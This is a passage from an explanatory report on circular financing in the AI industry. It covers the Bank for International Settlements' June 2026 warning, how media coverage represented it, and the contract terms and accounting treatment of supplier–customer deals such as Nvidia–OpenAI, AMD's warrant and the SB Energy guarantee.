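# Circular financing among AI firms and the BIS warning of June 2026

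## What the BIS said in June 2026

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), founded in 1930 and based in Basel, Switzerland, is a bank and a meeting place for central banks. Sixty-three central banks own it, and by the BIS's own figures their countries account for about 95% of world GDP. It offers them banking services and research. The BIS says its research "informs the work of policymakers everywhere", but no central bank, regulator or company has to act on it. The Annual Economic Report, its main publication, is written by BIS economists and carries a note that the member central banks do not necessarily share the economists' views.

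In the 2026 edition, published on 28 June, the BIS warned about circular financing in the AI industry, among many other things. In these arrangements, a supplier invests in a customer, the customer commits to buy from the supplier, and some of the money returns to the supplier as revenue. The warning was short and much more guarded than some of the coverage.

### The companies and the loop

Four kinds of company take part in these deals. Chip makers, chiefly Nvidia, supply the processors that AI models run on. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, which build data centres and rent out computing power. The BIS usually counts five of them: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, though some of its graphs cover seven or nine. AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the leading models and buy enormous amounts of computing power. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer cloud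 companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

In a hypothetical example of circular financing, a chip maker pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI lab, and the lab signs a contract to buy $30 billion of its chips over five years. The lab can pay for the first third of those chips with the chip maker's $10 billion, which the chip maker then reports as sales. The other $20 billion has to come from the lab's customers, other investors, or lenders.

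Suppose a pension fund had bought the shares instead. That would be arm's length financing, meaning money from a party that is not also selling to the firm under a linked deal. The lab would get the same $10 billion and could buy the same chips. If the lab then failed, the pension fund would lose its investment and the chip maker would lose its remaining orders. In the circular version, the chip maker takes both losses at once. But the loop is not improper in itself. The chips are real, the lab uses them, and the chip maker shares in the gains if the lab does well.

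### Four pressure points

The warning is part of a longer argument about the world economy. *Progress and peril* (2026), the first chapter of the BIS's report, begins by explaining why the American tariff rises of 2025 did surprisingly little damage. AI is part of the explanation, because spending on chips, data centres and power supply lifted American investment and Asian exports, while optimism about AI held share prices up and kept credit cheap. Then, in late February 2026, war began in Iran, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut the flow of crude oil by more than 10 million barrels a day. Markets fell but soon recovered. The BIS's economists are worried because this resilience rested on easy financial conditions, interest-rate cuts and the AI boom, all of which have come under strain. They name four pressure points and do not rank them.

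The chapter begins with inflation. Global inflation had risen by half a percentage point since the war began, and plastics and fertilisers cost about 50% more. The BIS expected some of these increases to pass through supply chains even after oil prices fell back. Inflation matters for AI because central banks raise interest rates to fight it, and the BIS thinks higher rates are one way the boom in asset prices could end.

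The BIS then considers whether AI investment is sustainable. The five hyperscalers were on course to put more than a trillion dollars into AI-related capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) over 2025 and 2026. That outpaced their earnings and free cash flow, so some borrowed. The economists suspect that each company spends so much partly because it expects only a few winners, and they cite a model in which the race can leave the industry as a whole worse off. Shortages of electricity and advanced chips may add to the risk, since firms sign long contracts to secure future capacity and remain bound by them if demand disappoints. The BIS compares the AI boom to the canal mania of the 1830s, Britain's railway mania in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dotcom boom. In each case, on its reading, a real breakthrough drew in more capital than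 the eventual returns could justify, and a recession followed. If returns on AI disappoint, financing could dry up suddenly and the boom could turn into a long slump in investment.

The BIS discusses circular financing in a passage headed "Financial vulnerabilities as amplifiers", not in the text of that argument, although the notes to one graph show that the model of the investment race includes it. An amplifier is a weakness that does not start a crisis but increases the damage from a shock. Throughout the passage, the economists describe how existing weaknesses could make the consequences worse if inflation rises significantly or AI investment turns to a bust. They begin with high share prices and the larger part of their wealth that households now hold in shares. They then discuss the debts of hyperscalers, AI labs and the contractors that build data centres, then the opacity of AI financing,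 and then private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and other non-banks make outside public markets.

Since 2022, governments in advanced economies have run deficits averaging 1.9% of GDP, compared with 1.1% over the two decades before the pandemic, after adjusting for the business cycle and excluding interest payments. They would therefore have less room to cushion a downturn, whatever caused it.

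### The passage itself

The BIS discussed circular financing in one six-sentence paragraph about the opacity of AI-sector financing. It began by stating that this opacity "compounds these vulnerabilities", and then made three points.

The BIS describes chip makers and hyperscalers taking equity stakes in AI labs or neoclouds, "who in turn commit to multi-year purchases of chips or computing power". It calls this the most prominent of a "complex web of private arrangements". The BIS does not specify in that sentence that the labs and neoclouds buy from the same companies that invested in them, which would make the arrangement circular. It makes that link in the small print under the accompanying graph, where it defines circular financing as hyperscalers taking stakes in AI labs "in exchange for" purchase commitments, "thus rechannelling capital back to investors as revenue".

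The two definitions differ slightly. The one in the note omits chip makers and neoclouds, although the graph above it has a bar for chip makers. Its wording is also stronger, because "in exchange for" means that one deal was made in return for the other, whereas "in turn" could describe two deals that happened to follow one another. Which wording fits better depends on the contracts, and the BIS does not discuss any particular contract in the chapter.

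The BIS also says that hyperscalers increasingly leave the construction of data centres to third parties and then rent the finished facilities from them. The leases are long but contain exit clauses, so a data centre's owner may have borrowed against many years of rent that the tenant can, on some terms, stop paying. The BIS discusses these leases in the same paragraph as circular financing because both are opaque, although the leases do not involve a supplier funding its customer.

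Finally, the BIS writes that the terms of "such deals" are typically poorly disclosed, "with risks of the same ...". Pledging an asset means promising it to a lender as security. If a company pledges the same chips or building to two lenders, each believes it has protection that only one can use, and they find out when the borrower fails. This is the most alarming claim in the paragraph but also the least supported, since the BIS gives no example of double pledging and cites no source. It is also unclear whether "such deals" means the leases, the circular deals or both. The worry fits the leases more naturally, since lenders take assets like data centres as security, but a neocloud that borrows against its chips could also pledge them twice.

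The BIS said that these arrangements together make up a "sizeable share" of the sector's financing and future revenue. It based this on its own tally of announced commitments, drawn from company announcements, regulatory filings and press reports.

The BIS chapter gives two reasons why circular financing could endanger the financial system. The first is that outsiders cannot see who owes what to whom. The second, which would hold even if every contract were public, is that the same companies are one another's investors, suppliers and customers, so a loss at one quickly becomes a loss at several. The chapter's discussion of prudential policy (the rules meant to keep the financial system safe) observes that AI financing "has become more concentrated and circular within the ecosystem". It lists this alongside the growth of private credit and the larger role of hedge funds that borrow heavily,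 and adds that such interlinkages "could turn into powerful amplifiers at times of stress". Better disclosure would address the first problem but do much less about the second, except that investors who could see the links might price them properly.

The general manager, Pablo Hernández de Cos, treated circular financing the same way when he presented the report in Basel. In *Strengthening foundations for the future*, Hernández de Cos (2026) went through the four pressure points and described the third as "amplification from existing financial vulnerabilities". He mentioned circular deals in part of one sentence, after discussing the debts of AI firms. The "opaque and circular financing structures of some AI activities", he said, along with the growth of private credit, "further highlight the potential for financial amplification". He was referring to only some AI activities. In his account,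 the shock itself comes from disappointment with AI or higher interest rates.

### What the headlines made of it

Zhang Yaqi (2026) covered the report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn under a headline that translates roughly as "The BIS thinks the collapse of the AI bubble and of 'circular financing' may become one of the greatest risks to the global financial system." The part about AI is defensible, because an AI bust is close to one of the four pressure points, although the BIS did not use the word "bubble" for it. But the BIS treated circular financing as an amplifier, and did not rank its collapse alongside inflation or public debt as a risk of its own.

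Coverage also often invoked 2008. The headline of The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) continued "as hard as the 2008 financial crisis", and Zhang's summary referred to a credit tsunami on the scale of 2008. The comparison has a basis in the chapter. In the paragraph after the one on circular financing, the BIS says that credit spreads (the extra interest that companies pay over a safe rate) tend to rise when share prices fall. It says that large simultaneous falls in stock and credit markets are rare, but cites the 2008 financial crisis and the "dash for cash" of March 2020 as precedents. It adds that another sudden repricing of risk could be "similarly disruptive" if it froze lending to companies, and names a rise in interest rates and a bust in AI as possible triggers.

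The BIS compared a sudden repricing of risk with 2008, and an AI bust is only one of two possible triggers for it. The paragraph does not mention circular financing. Both journalists left out the BIS's other precedent, March 2020, so readers of the headlines saw only the bad end of a wide range of outcomes. In March 2020, investors sold even government bonds to raise cash as the pandemic spread, central banks bought assets on a huge scale, and the worst of the market panic was over within weeks. The 2008 crisis brought down large banks and led to years of weak growth.

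The Next Web's summary line contains a smaller slip, linking the risk of double pledging to chip makers that take stakes in labs. In the chapter, the remark about pledging comes directly after the mention of leases.

Nick Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, gives a better account. Its headline is also dramatic (the boom is "headed for a reckoning"), but the article reports that the BIS stopped short of calling the boom a bubble, and it treats the financing as something that would make a bust more dangerous. It also quotes another BIS official, Zhang Tao, who told the South China Morning Post that a correction could unwind "much faster than ...". Lichtenberg attributes this to the amount of financing that runs through hedge funds and private credit. This point is also about how fast and how far the damage would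 spread once something had gone wrong.

Other outlets hardly mentioned the deals. Il Sole 24 Ore (2026), the Italian business daily, covered bond markets and public debt and gave AI financing one sentence, taken from the BIS press release. That release, *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026), describes AI financing as "increasingly leveraged", with "complex interactions within the AI supply chain", but does not use the word "circular". If the BIS had regarded circular financing as one of the main dangers to the global financial system, it would probably have mentioned it in its summary for journalists.

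The BIS's paragraph on circular financing does not say that the deals inflate demand, a common claim that AI companies look busier than they are because suppliers are paying for their own sales. The closest wording is the graph note about capital returning to investors "as revenue", which describes where the money goes but not whether the labs would have bought fewer chips without it. The report's overview, *From resilience to robustness?* (2026), mentions "increasingly opaque financing of AI activities" but not circular deals. The second chapter, *High public debt and shifting financial markets* (2026), is about government bonds and the hedge funds that trade them, and AI financing plays no part in its argument. The third is about stablecoins and other digital money. Inflated demand may still be a real problem, but the evidence for it has to come from outside these passages.

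## The contracts: what the deals oblige each firm to do

For some of the deals, the contracts show whether the customer agreed to buy in exchange for the supplier's support, the point on which the BIS's two definitions differ. They also determine who must pay if demand for AI falls short, which probably matters more to the financial system than the route the money takes.

Listed American companies must disclose important contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when they made these deals and had no such duty, so much of what outsiders know comes from their suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 13,000 public documents about links between AI organisations, but cautions that such documents omit private deals.

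Companies also announce deals at different stages. A letter of intent records what two companies hope to agree, and normally obliges neither to complete the deal. A definitive agreement is the contract itself, but payments under it may still depend on a delivery, a loan or a share price.

### The $100 billion that nobody owed

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI (Lichtenberg, 2025). The industry measures data centres by the power they draw, and 10 gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, acknowledged that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia" (quoted in Goswami, 2026). If the companies had signed this deal, it would have fitted the BIS's definition almost perfectly.

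Nvidia and OpenAI never signed a definitive agreement for their $100 billion partnership. In November 2025 Nvidia warned investors that there was "no assurance" of one, according to Global Finance's *AI's Financial Circle Game*. In December Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the partnership was still at the letter-of-intent stage, Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026 Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would consider OpenAI's funding rounds one at a time, according to Fortune (2026). Later that month the companies dropped the plan, and Nvidia moved to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares instead, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026). The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* attributes the failure to doubts inside Nvidia.

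The replacement deal is simpler and limits Nvidia's possible loss more clearly. If OpenAI fails, Nvidia loses what it paid for the shares and any orders OpenAI would have placed. Some of the $30 billion will presumably still return to Nvidia, because OpenAI buys its chips. But a share purchase without a matching order would fit the BIS's definition only loosely.

Nvidia's accounts do not make clear how much of the $30 billion it has paid. In its report for the quarter ending 26 July, Nvidia (2026) recorded $31 billion of net additions to its stakes in private companies over half a year, without a breakdown by company. It had promised to invest another $25 billion, most of it by January 2027, in AI model makers, firms that finance infrastructure, and other private companies. Those promises depend on contingencies that Nvidia does not specify.

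In July 2026, five months after Huang's denial, Goswami still described the abandoned plan as a commitment, writing that Nvidia had "committed to investing up to $100 billion" in OpenAI. Anyone who adds up deals from their headlines will count $100 billion that Nvidia was never obliged to invest. The BIS tally could contain the same kind of error, because it draws partly on announcements and press reports.

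### Buying shares in the customer

Of the deals that went ahead, the one that Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced in November 2025 comes closest to the BIS's definition. According to Global Finance, Microsoft and Nvidia together put about $15 billion into Anthropic, which will spend about $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud services and Nvidia's chips. That investment would cover half of these purchases if Anthropic spent all of it on them.

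Nvidia and Microsoft would both lose on their shares in Anthropic if it failed. Nvidia generally collects its money shortly after it delivers the chips, although it has given some creditworthy customers with large projects between 90 days and a year to pay. If a customer failed, Nvidia would therefore lose more from missing future orders than from unpaid past ones. A cloud company is in a worse position, because it buys the chips and fits out the data centre first, then earns the money back over years of rental. If Anthropic stopped paying, Microsoft would have to find someone else to use the machines, and few companies would want them in a general slump.

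Microsoft, whose relationship with OpenAI is much older, also both invests in the company and sells to it, but in very different proportions. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), a fierce critique of the AI labs' finances, puts Microsoft's investment at roughly $13 billion over successive funding rounds. OpenAI has committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Goswami. Microsoft's investment would cover only about a twentieth of that commitment, even if OpenAI had spent none of the money on anything else.

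The deal is circular in form, but most of it is a very large supply contract with a customer that loses money, so it is poor evidence that Microsoft is paying for its own sales. Microsoft's exposure is no smaller as a result. If Microsoft builds capacity for OpenAI and OpenAI cannot pay, Microsoft loses just as much whether its stake had covered a twentieth of the bill or half of it.

Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic is another of this type. Amazon invested $4 billion in September 2023 and committed another $4 billion in November 2024, when Anthropic made Amazon's cloud arm its primary cloud and training partner. Anthropic also committed to use Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Grogan argues that such deals remove a normal check on spending, because an ordinary investor would press a young company to spend less on computing, while an investor that sells the computing has reason to want it to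 spend more. The argument has some merit, but Amazon also loses if Anthropic wastes money, because its stake becomes worth less, and Anthropic has other investors who earn nothing from its cloud bills.

Oracle's contract with OpenAI shows that a supplier can become dangerously dependent on one AI lab without investing in it. In 2025 Oracle agreed to supply $300 billion of computing power over five years, and Global Finance reports no accompanying Oracle investment in OpenAI. On those terms it is an ordinary supply contract. Yet Oracle's shares fell by 30% in a single quarter, as investors worried about whether it could deliver the capacity and whether OpenAI could pay for it.

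### AMD pays in its own shares

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, struck a deal with OpenAI on 5 October 2025 that gives OpenAI a stake in its supplier, rather than the reverse.

The terms of AMD's deal with OpenAI are unusually clear because AMD had to file them with the SEC. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes a warrant that gives OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a fixed price of one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages as it buys AMD's chips, starting when AMD delivers the first gigawatt and ending when purchases reach six gigawatts. Purchases by OpenAI's affiliates, or by approved third parties acting for it, also count.

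In addition to the chip purchases, AMD's share price must reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones. Whatever OpenAI has not earned lapses on 5 October 2030, or earlier if AMD ends the supply agreement because of a breach by OpenAI.

If OpenAI earned and kept the whole warrant and AMD's shares stood at $600, OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for 160 million shares worth $96 billion. Those shares amount to almost a tenth of AMD's stock, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs*. OpenAI could then sell shares to pay for more chips. The cash would come from stock-market investors, but the cost would fall on AMD's existing shareholders, who would own a smaller part of the company.

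OpenAI is bound to buy only the first gigawatt of what coverage presented as a six-gigawatt deal, though AMD may well sell all six. If demand for AI disappoints, OpenAI can forgo the rest of the warrant, and AMD would have to find other buyers for the remaining chips. AMD would keep the shares OpenAI had not earned, so it would lose less than if it had paid cash up front.

Because of its price targets, the warrant encourages OpenAI to buy chips most strongly during a boom. When AMD's shares are soaring, each purchase brings OpenAI closer to a valuable block of shares, which in effect makes the chips cheaper. In a slump, the targets move out of reach and OpenAI loses that discount, probably just when it finds it hardest to raise money. This seems to fit the BIS's idea of an amplifier better than its definition of circular financing.

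AMD's deal with OpenAI fits the stronger of the BIS's two wordings, because the warrant itself describes the shares as "a material inducement for OpenAI" to sign the supply agreement. AMD scheduled delivery of the first gigawatt for the second half of 2026, and OpenAI could earn no shares before then.

### Promising to buy what the customer cannot sell

Nvidia supports neoclouds in several ways. It owns about 5% of CoreWeave, which buys its chips, while OpenAI rents computing power from CoreWeave and has held a stake in it worth about $350 million, according to Global Finance in early 2026. Nvidia's stake in CoreWeave is a familiar kind of circular financing, but its promises to buy computing power back from neoclouds are more unusual.

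Under what Nvidia calls AI cloud agreements, a neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia commits to rent computing power from it. These commitments came to $36 billion at the end of July 2026. The neocloud can stop serving Nvidia whenever another customer offers a better rate. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers use the capacity or as Nvidia uses it for its own research. In some cases, Nvidia gets a share of the revenue from other customers. Nvidia does not name the neoclouds in its description of these agreements.

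Suppose Nvidia has promised to pay a neocloud $1 billion a year for a block of computing power if nobody else buys it. In good times a start-up offers $1.2 billion, the neocloud accepts, and Nvidia owes nothing. In bad times there are no other offers, and Nvidia has to pay $1 billion for computing power it may not need, probably while its chip sales are falling. The promise makes lending to the neocloud much safer, because Nvidia is a far stronger company than most neoclouds.

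The payments would start in Nvidia's 2028 financial year, which begins in early 2027, and are scheduled to total no more than $8 billion in any year through the 2031 financial year. Nvidia's revenue was $96 billion in the three months to July 2026, so it can afford these promises, at least while the boom lasts. The promises also make its customers' demand less independent, since a neocloud will buy more chips if it knows that Nvidia will rent the spare ones.

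Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of data-centre rent for some neoclouds, which have put $712 million into escrow (an account that a third party controls) as partial protection. It has signed data-centre leases worth another $20 billion that it expects to hand over to other companies, and it will have to pay the rent on any it cannot hand over.

A deal with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ties Nvidia's money to its chips even more directly. The $20 billion deal, made in 2025, lets xAI lease chips and eventually own them. Part of the funding came through a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for one transaction, and Nvidia invested in the vehicle, according to Global Finance. The Next Web cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia put in as much as $2 billion. That would have covered about a tenth of the deal, and the vehicle would have spent it on Nvidia's processors. The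 vehicle's other investors and lenders stand to lose more than Nvidia does if xAI stops paying. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, Nvidia's stake in xAI became SpaceX shares.

### A guarantee for OpenAI's landlord

In August 2026, two months after the BIS published its warning, Nvidia signed the largest of its promises. SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank owns, plans to build a very large data-centre campus called PORTS-Pike in southern Ohio and rent it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia (2026) announced that it would support the project's credit, become its exclusive supplier of AI computing equipment and invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI and SoftBank had invested $1 billion in SB Energy some months earlier. OpenAI will therefore rent from a company that it partly owns alongside Nvidia, its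 chip supplier.

Nvidia's help was necessary because OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, the mark of a fairly safe borrower. With a guarantee, lenders can rely on Nvidia's finances as well. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, "subject to limited exceptions". Like AMD's warrant, the deal explicitly links support to sales.

In July, newspapers reported a guarantee of up to $250 billion, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 4.5% during the day, which Fortune (2026) attributed to concern about circular financing. The signed version has a ceiling of $105 billion. Most of the reduction comes from covering a smaller part of the campus, although The Next Web interpreted it as Nvidia backing down under pressure from its shareholders, and the Wall Street Journal also reported that Nvidia was responding to their concerns. The $250 billion was for the whole site, or about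 $31 billion per gigawatt for 8 gigawatts of computing equipment. The $105 billion is for the first 4.25 gigawatts, or about $25 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia has an option to support the rest later, so its total exposure could grow again.

Accounts differ on what the guarantee covers. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) describes it as a promise about the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent. Nvidia writes in its quarterly report that the guarantees cover "defined portions of lease and power payments". Fortune's description includes both. Both accounts could be right if certain defaults by OpenAI trigger the guarantee and the amount Nvidia then pays depends on how much value SB Energy can recover from the site. Either way, Nvidia is taking on the risk that OpenAI fails, so Dina's headline is too reassuring.

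According to Dina, if OpenAI defaults, SB Energy first has to look for a new tenant at the same price. If it finds none, it has to try to sell. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, and OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia.

Suppose OpenAI stops paying for a finished part of the campus on which Nvidia has guaranteed $12 billion. If another AI company takes over at the same rent, Nvidia pays nothing. If no tenant appears and SB Energy can recover only $7 billion by selling, Nvidia pays $5 billion and OpenAI owes Nvidia that amount.

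These protections would work well if OpenAI failed because a competitor had beaten it, since the competitor might want the building. They would be much weaker in the general AI bust that concerns the BIS, when the whole financial system might need them. A sale would bring in little because other AI companies would be cutting back too, and a claim on an insolvent OpenAI would be worth almost nothing.

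The guarantee supports the land, power supply and buildings, but most of the project's cost is in the chips. It does not cover the full cost of the campus or everything that OpenAI owes under the lease. The Next Web puts the cost of the full project, including chips, above $500 billion. It also describes a possible separate agreement to finance up to $350 billion of chip purchases, which Nvidia would help to arrange but would not guarantee outright. The lenders would depend on OpenAI and on the resale value of used chips for repayment.

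Nvidia's guarantee for each part of the campus generally takes effect only when the lease on that part begins. Construction has nine phases, and OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028. If the AI boom ended in 2027, Nvidia would probably owe nothing under these guarantees, and the losses would fall on SB Energy and any construction lenders. After a phase opens, the maximum that Nvidia might owe on it declines over the 20-year lease. The guarantees also end if OpenAI achieves a satisfactory credit rating, after which the landlord could rely only on OpenAI, even if OpenAI later ran into trouble.

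In November, Kress, who became interim chief executive after Nvidia ousted Huang, further clarified that the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). By then the ceiling on all of Nvidia's guarantees had risen to $118 billion, and Kress promised to remain selective about future financing, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had paid nothing under any of the guarantees by 25 October.

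On current earnings, Nvidia could almost certainly survive paying the full $105 billion. It made a profit of $64.9 billion in its third quarter, so the whole sum is less than two quarters' profit, and it would not fall due all at once. DataCenterNews reports that Nvidia also estimates it will receive $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue from each generation of equipment at the site. But both the profits and the estimate depend on the boom continuing. Nvidia's income could therefore fall when its guarantees come due, which makes them less reassuring than its latest results suggest, even if it remains solvent.

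### Leaving before the building opens

The BIS was also worried about leases that let the tenant leave early. Such leases are circular only if the tenant's supplier helps pay for the building.

Nvidia mentions no such right for OpenAI in its description of the Ohio guarantees. Anthropic, though, has a way out of its $45 billion contract to rent a 460-megawatt data centre in West Virginia from Nscale, a young neocloud. Nscale will fill the data centre with Nvidia's chips. *Huang told Nscale to 'try less sleep'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic can withdraw if Nscale's funding for the project misses a deadline. This exit comes at the start of the project, so it protects Anthropic from waiting for a building that nobody finances but does not let it abandon a finished one.

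The deadline was a concern because Nscale had no binding financing commitments for the infrastructure it needed to serve Anthropic, as it disclosed in September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Considers Billions in Credit Backing for Nscale’s Anthropic Center*, 2026). In late October, Nvidia was in talks to guarantee some of the debt but had not signed an agreement with Nscale, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project*.

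According to Long Yue of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Nvidia's proposed guarantee would probably exceed $5 billion and would cover the data centre itself, but not the chips or Anthropic's rental contract. If Nscale failed to make its construction payments, Nvidia would make them, take over the site temporarily and help find a buyer or a new tenant. The guarantee would let Nscale borrow at the interest rates of a much safer company.

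At the end of October, Anthropic's $45 billion commitment depended on Nscale securing funding, which lenders might not provide without a guarantee that Nvidia had not given. The contract was therefore much less certain than its headline value suggests. If AI demand fell before the funding was in place, Anthropic could withdraw, and Nscale would have the site but bear the costs it had already incurred. A guarantee would shift some of that risk to Nvidia.

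### Which deals are circular

Suppliers' purchases of shares in Anthropic and OpenAI fit the BIS's definition most closely. The strongest public evidence of an explicit exchange comes from two other deals, in which AMD and Nvidia state in their filings that they gave support in return for business. AMD gave its own shares and Nvidia gave a guarantee, so a narrow reading of "circular financing" leaves out both deals, even though the supplier is plainly helping the customer to buy. The largest commitments in the table, Oracle's and Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI, are mostly or entirely supply contracts.

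| Deal | Supplier's support | Firm or conditional in late 2026 | Who is exposed if demand falls short | Fit with the BIS definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI, 2025 plan | Up to $100 billion in cash for shares | Dropped; a $30 billion share purchase replaced it | Nvidia, on its shares and future orders | Close, had they signed; looser for the replacement |
| Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic | About $15 billion in cash for shares | Purchases of about $30 billion, as announced | Microsoft most, then Nvidia | Close |
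| Microsoft and OpenAI | About $13 billion in cash for shares | $250 billion purchase commitment | Microsoft, on its shares and capacity | Close in form, but the stake is small beside the purchases |
| Oracle and OpenAI | None reported | $300 billion contract over five years | Oracle | Ordinary supply contract |
| AMD and OpenAI | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | One gigawatt firm, five conditional | AMD and its shareholders | Reversed: the customer gets the stake |
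| Nvidia and neoclouds | Promises to rent up to $36 billion of capacity | Firm, but shrinks as others use the capacity | Nvidia | Partial: a purchase promise, sometimes beside a stake |
| Nvidia, SB Energy and OpenAI | Guarantee of up to $105 billion | Signed; takes effect in stages from 2028 | SB Energy and its lenders, then Nvidia for part of the loss | A lease with a supplier's guarantee |
| Nvidia, Nscale and Anthropic | Guarantee, probably above $5 billion | Unsigned at the end of October | Nscale and its lenders | Ordinary supply contract unless Nvidia signs |

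## The accounts: whether the deals inflate demand, and how much is circular

Critics of circular financing often say that suppliers are paying for their own sales, which makes demand for AI look stronger than it is. The BIS did not make that claim, but its warning would be more serious if the claim were true. Lenders and shareholders decide how much to risk on AI partly by looking at how much chip makers and cloud companies sell. If they overestimate demand because of those sales, they will lend and invest too much, and lose more when they find out.

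### When the seller supplies the money

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends all of it on chips that cost the chip maker $3 billion to make. The chip maker books $10 billion of revenue and, after subtracting the cost of making the chips, $7 billion of gross profit. Its $10 billion investment comes back as payment for the chips, so its cash falls by the $3 billion it spent making them. It also holds a $10 billion stake in the lab.

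If a pension fund had put up the money instead, the chip maker would report the same revenue and profit, but its cash would rise by $7 billion. An investor who looked only at sales and margins could not tell the two cases apart, but the cash flow statement and the list of investments would show the difference.

Suppose the lab then fails. The chip maker writes its stake down to zero and records a $10 billion loss. Overall, it has lost $3 billion, the cost of making chips that it in effect gave away.

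| | Chip maker funds the lab | Pension fund funds the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Gross profit | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Change in the chip maker's cash | Down $3 billion | Up $7 billion |
| Chip maker's stake in the lab | $10 billion | None |
| Chip maker's overall result if the lab fails | $3 billion loss | $7 billion profit |

The chip maker records the profit in the year of the sale and may have to write down its investment several years later. The write-down does not reduce the earlier revenue and normally appears on a separate line for investment gains and losses, so the chip maker's reported gross margins of 70% do not change. By then, investors may have paid a high price for its shares because of those margins.

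When the stake covers only part of the purchase, the chip maker can come out ahead even if the lab fails. If the lab buys $30 billion of chips that cost $9 billion to make, and the chip maker supplies $10 billion of the money, the chip maker's cash rises by $11 billion, and it keeps that gain if the lab then fails. Ignoring tax and other running costs, a chip maker with a 70% margin loses money overall only if its stake exceeds 70% of what the lab buys.

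### The accounting rules

Under the Financial Accounting Standards Board's rules for American companies, a supplier that pays a customer has to subtract the payment from its revenue, unless it receives something distinct in return at a fair price. A chip maker that sells $10 billion of chips and sends the buyer a $1 billion rebate reports $9 billion of revenue. Shares in the buyer count as something distinct, so buying them at a fair price leaves revenue at $10 billion. But if the chip maker pays $10 billion for shares worth $8 billion, the extra $2 billion is a discount, and the chip maker should report $8 billion of revenue.

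The accounting depends on fair prices, which can be hard to establish. Shares in a private lab do not trade on a market, so the best check is whether outside investors paid the same price in the same funding round. A similar difficulty arises when Nvidia rents computing power back from a neocloud that bought its chips. If Nvidia pays the going rate for capacity it can use, it records all the revenue from the chip sale. If it overpays, it should subtract the excess from that revenue, but someone has to judge the going rate.

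A supplier that gives a customer its own shares or warrants must also subtract their value from revenue, so AMD should report less revenue from OpenAI than OpenAI pays. Companies generally fix that value on the day they grant the warrant, allowing for the chance that the share price never reaches the warrant's targets. The accounts therefore understate this kind of discount most in a boom. If AMD's shares reach $600, OpenAI could hold $96 billion of them, but AMD will have subtracted only the much smaller original value.

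How a company accounts for a stake depends on whether the shares are publicly traded and how much influence the company has. It revalues publicly traded shares at the market price every quarter and includes the gain or loss in its profit. It may keep shares in a private lab at cost until comparable shares sell at a different price or there are signs that its shares have lost value. If it has significant influence over a lab, which usually means a stake of at least 20%, it may have to record its share of the lab's profits or losses instead. Microsoft has used this method for OpenAI, so OpenAI's losses have reduced Microsoft's reported profits.

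Rising valuations have had a much larger effect at Amazon. By February 2026, according to Grogan, Amazon valued its $8 billion investment in Anthropic at $60.6 billion. It classed the stake as a "Level 3" asset, which means the valuation relies on estimates that outsiders cannot observe in a market. Grogan objects that Amazon is setting the value of its own investment. This is less worrying because others were buying too. Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month at a valuation of $380 billion. In November it was aiming for a stock-market debut at $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Amazon's estimate looks cautious so far, but the later prices come from the same boom, so they cannot show what the stake would fetch in a bust.

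Gains on such stakes accounted for roughly half of Google's and Amazon's AI profits in the first quarter of 2026, according to the newsletter longyield, citing Fortune. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion because it had issued notes that convert into its shares, and the notes became a larger liability as the shares rose. The same rise in Anthropic's value thus produced profits for its investors and a loss for Anthropic, though no cash moved in either case. The evidence that circular deals have inflated suppliers' profits in this way is stronger than the evidence that they have inflated sales. If valuations fall, those profits will turn into losses just as suppliers are losing orders.

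### What a backlog shows

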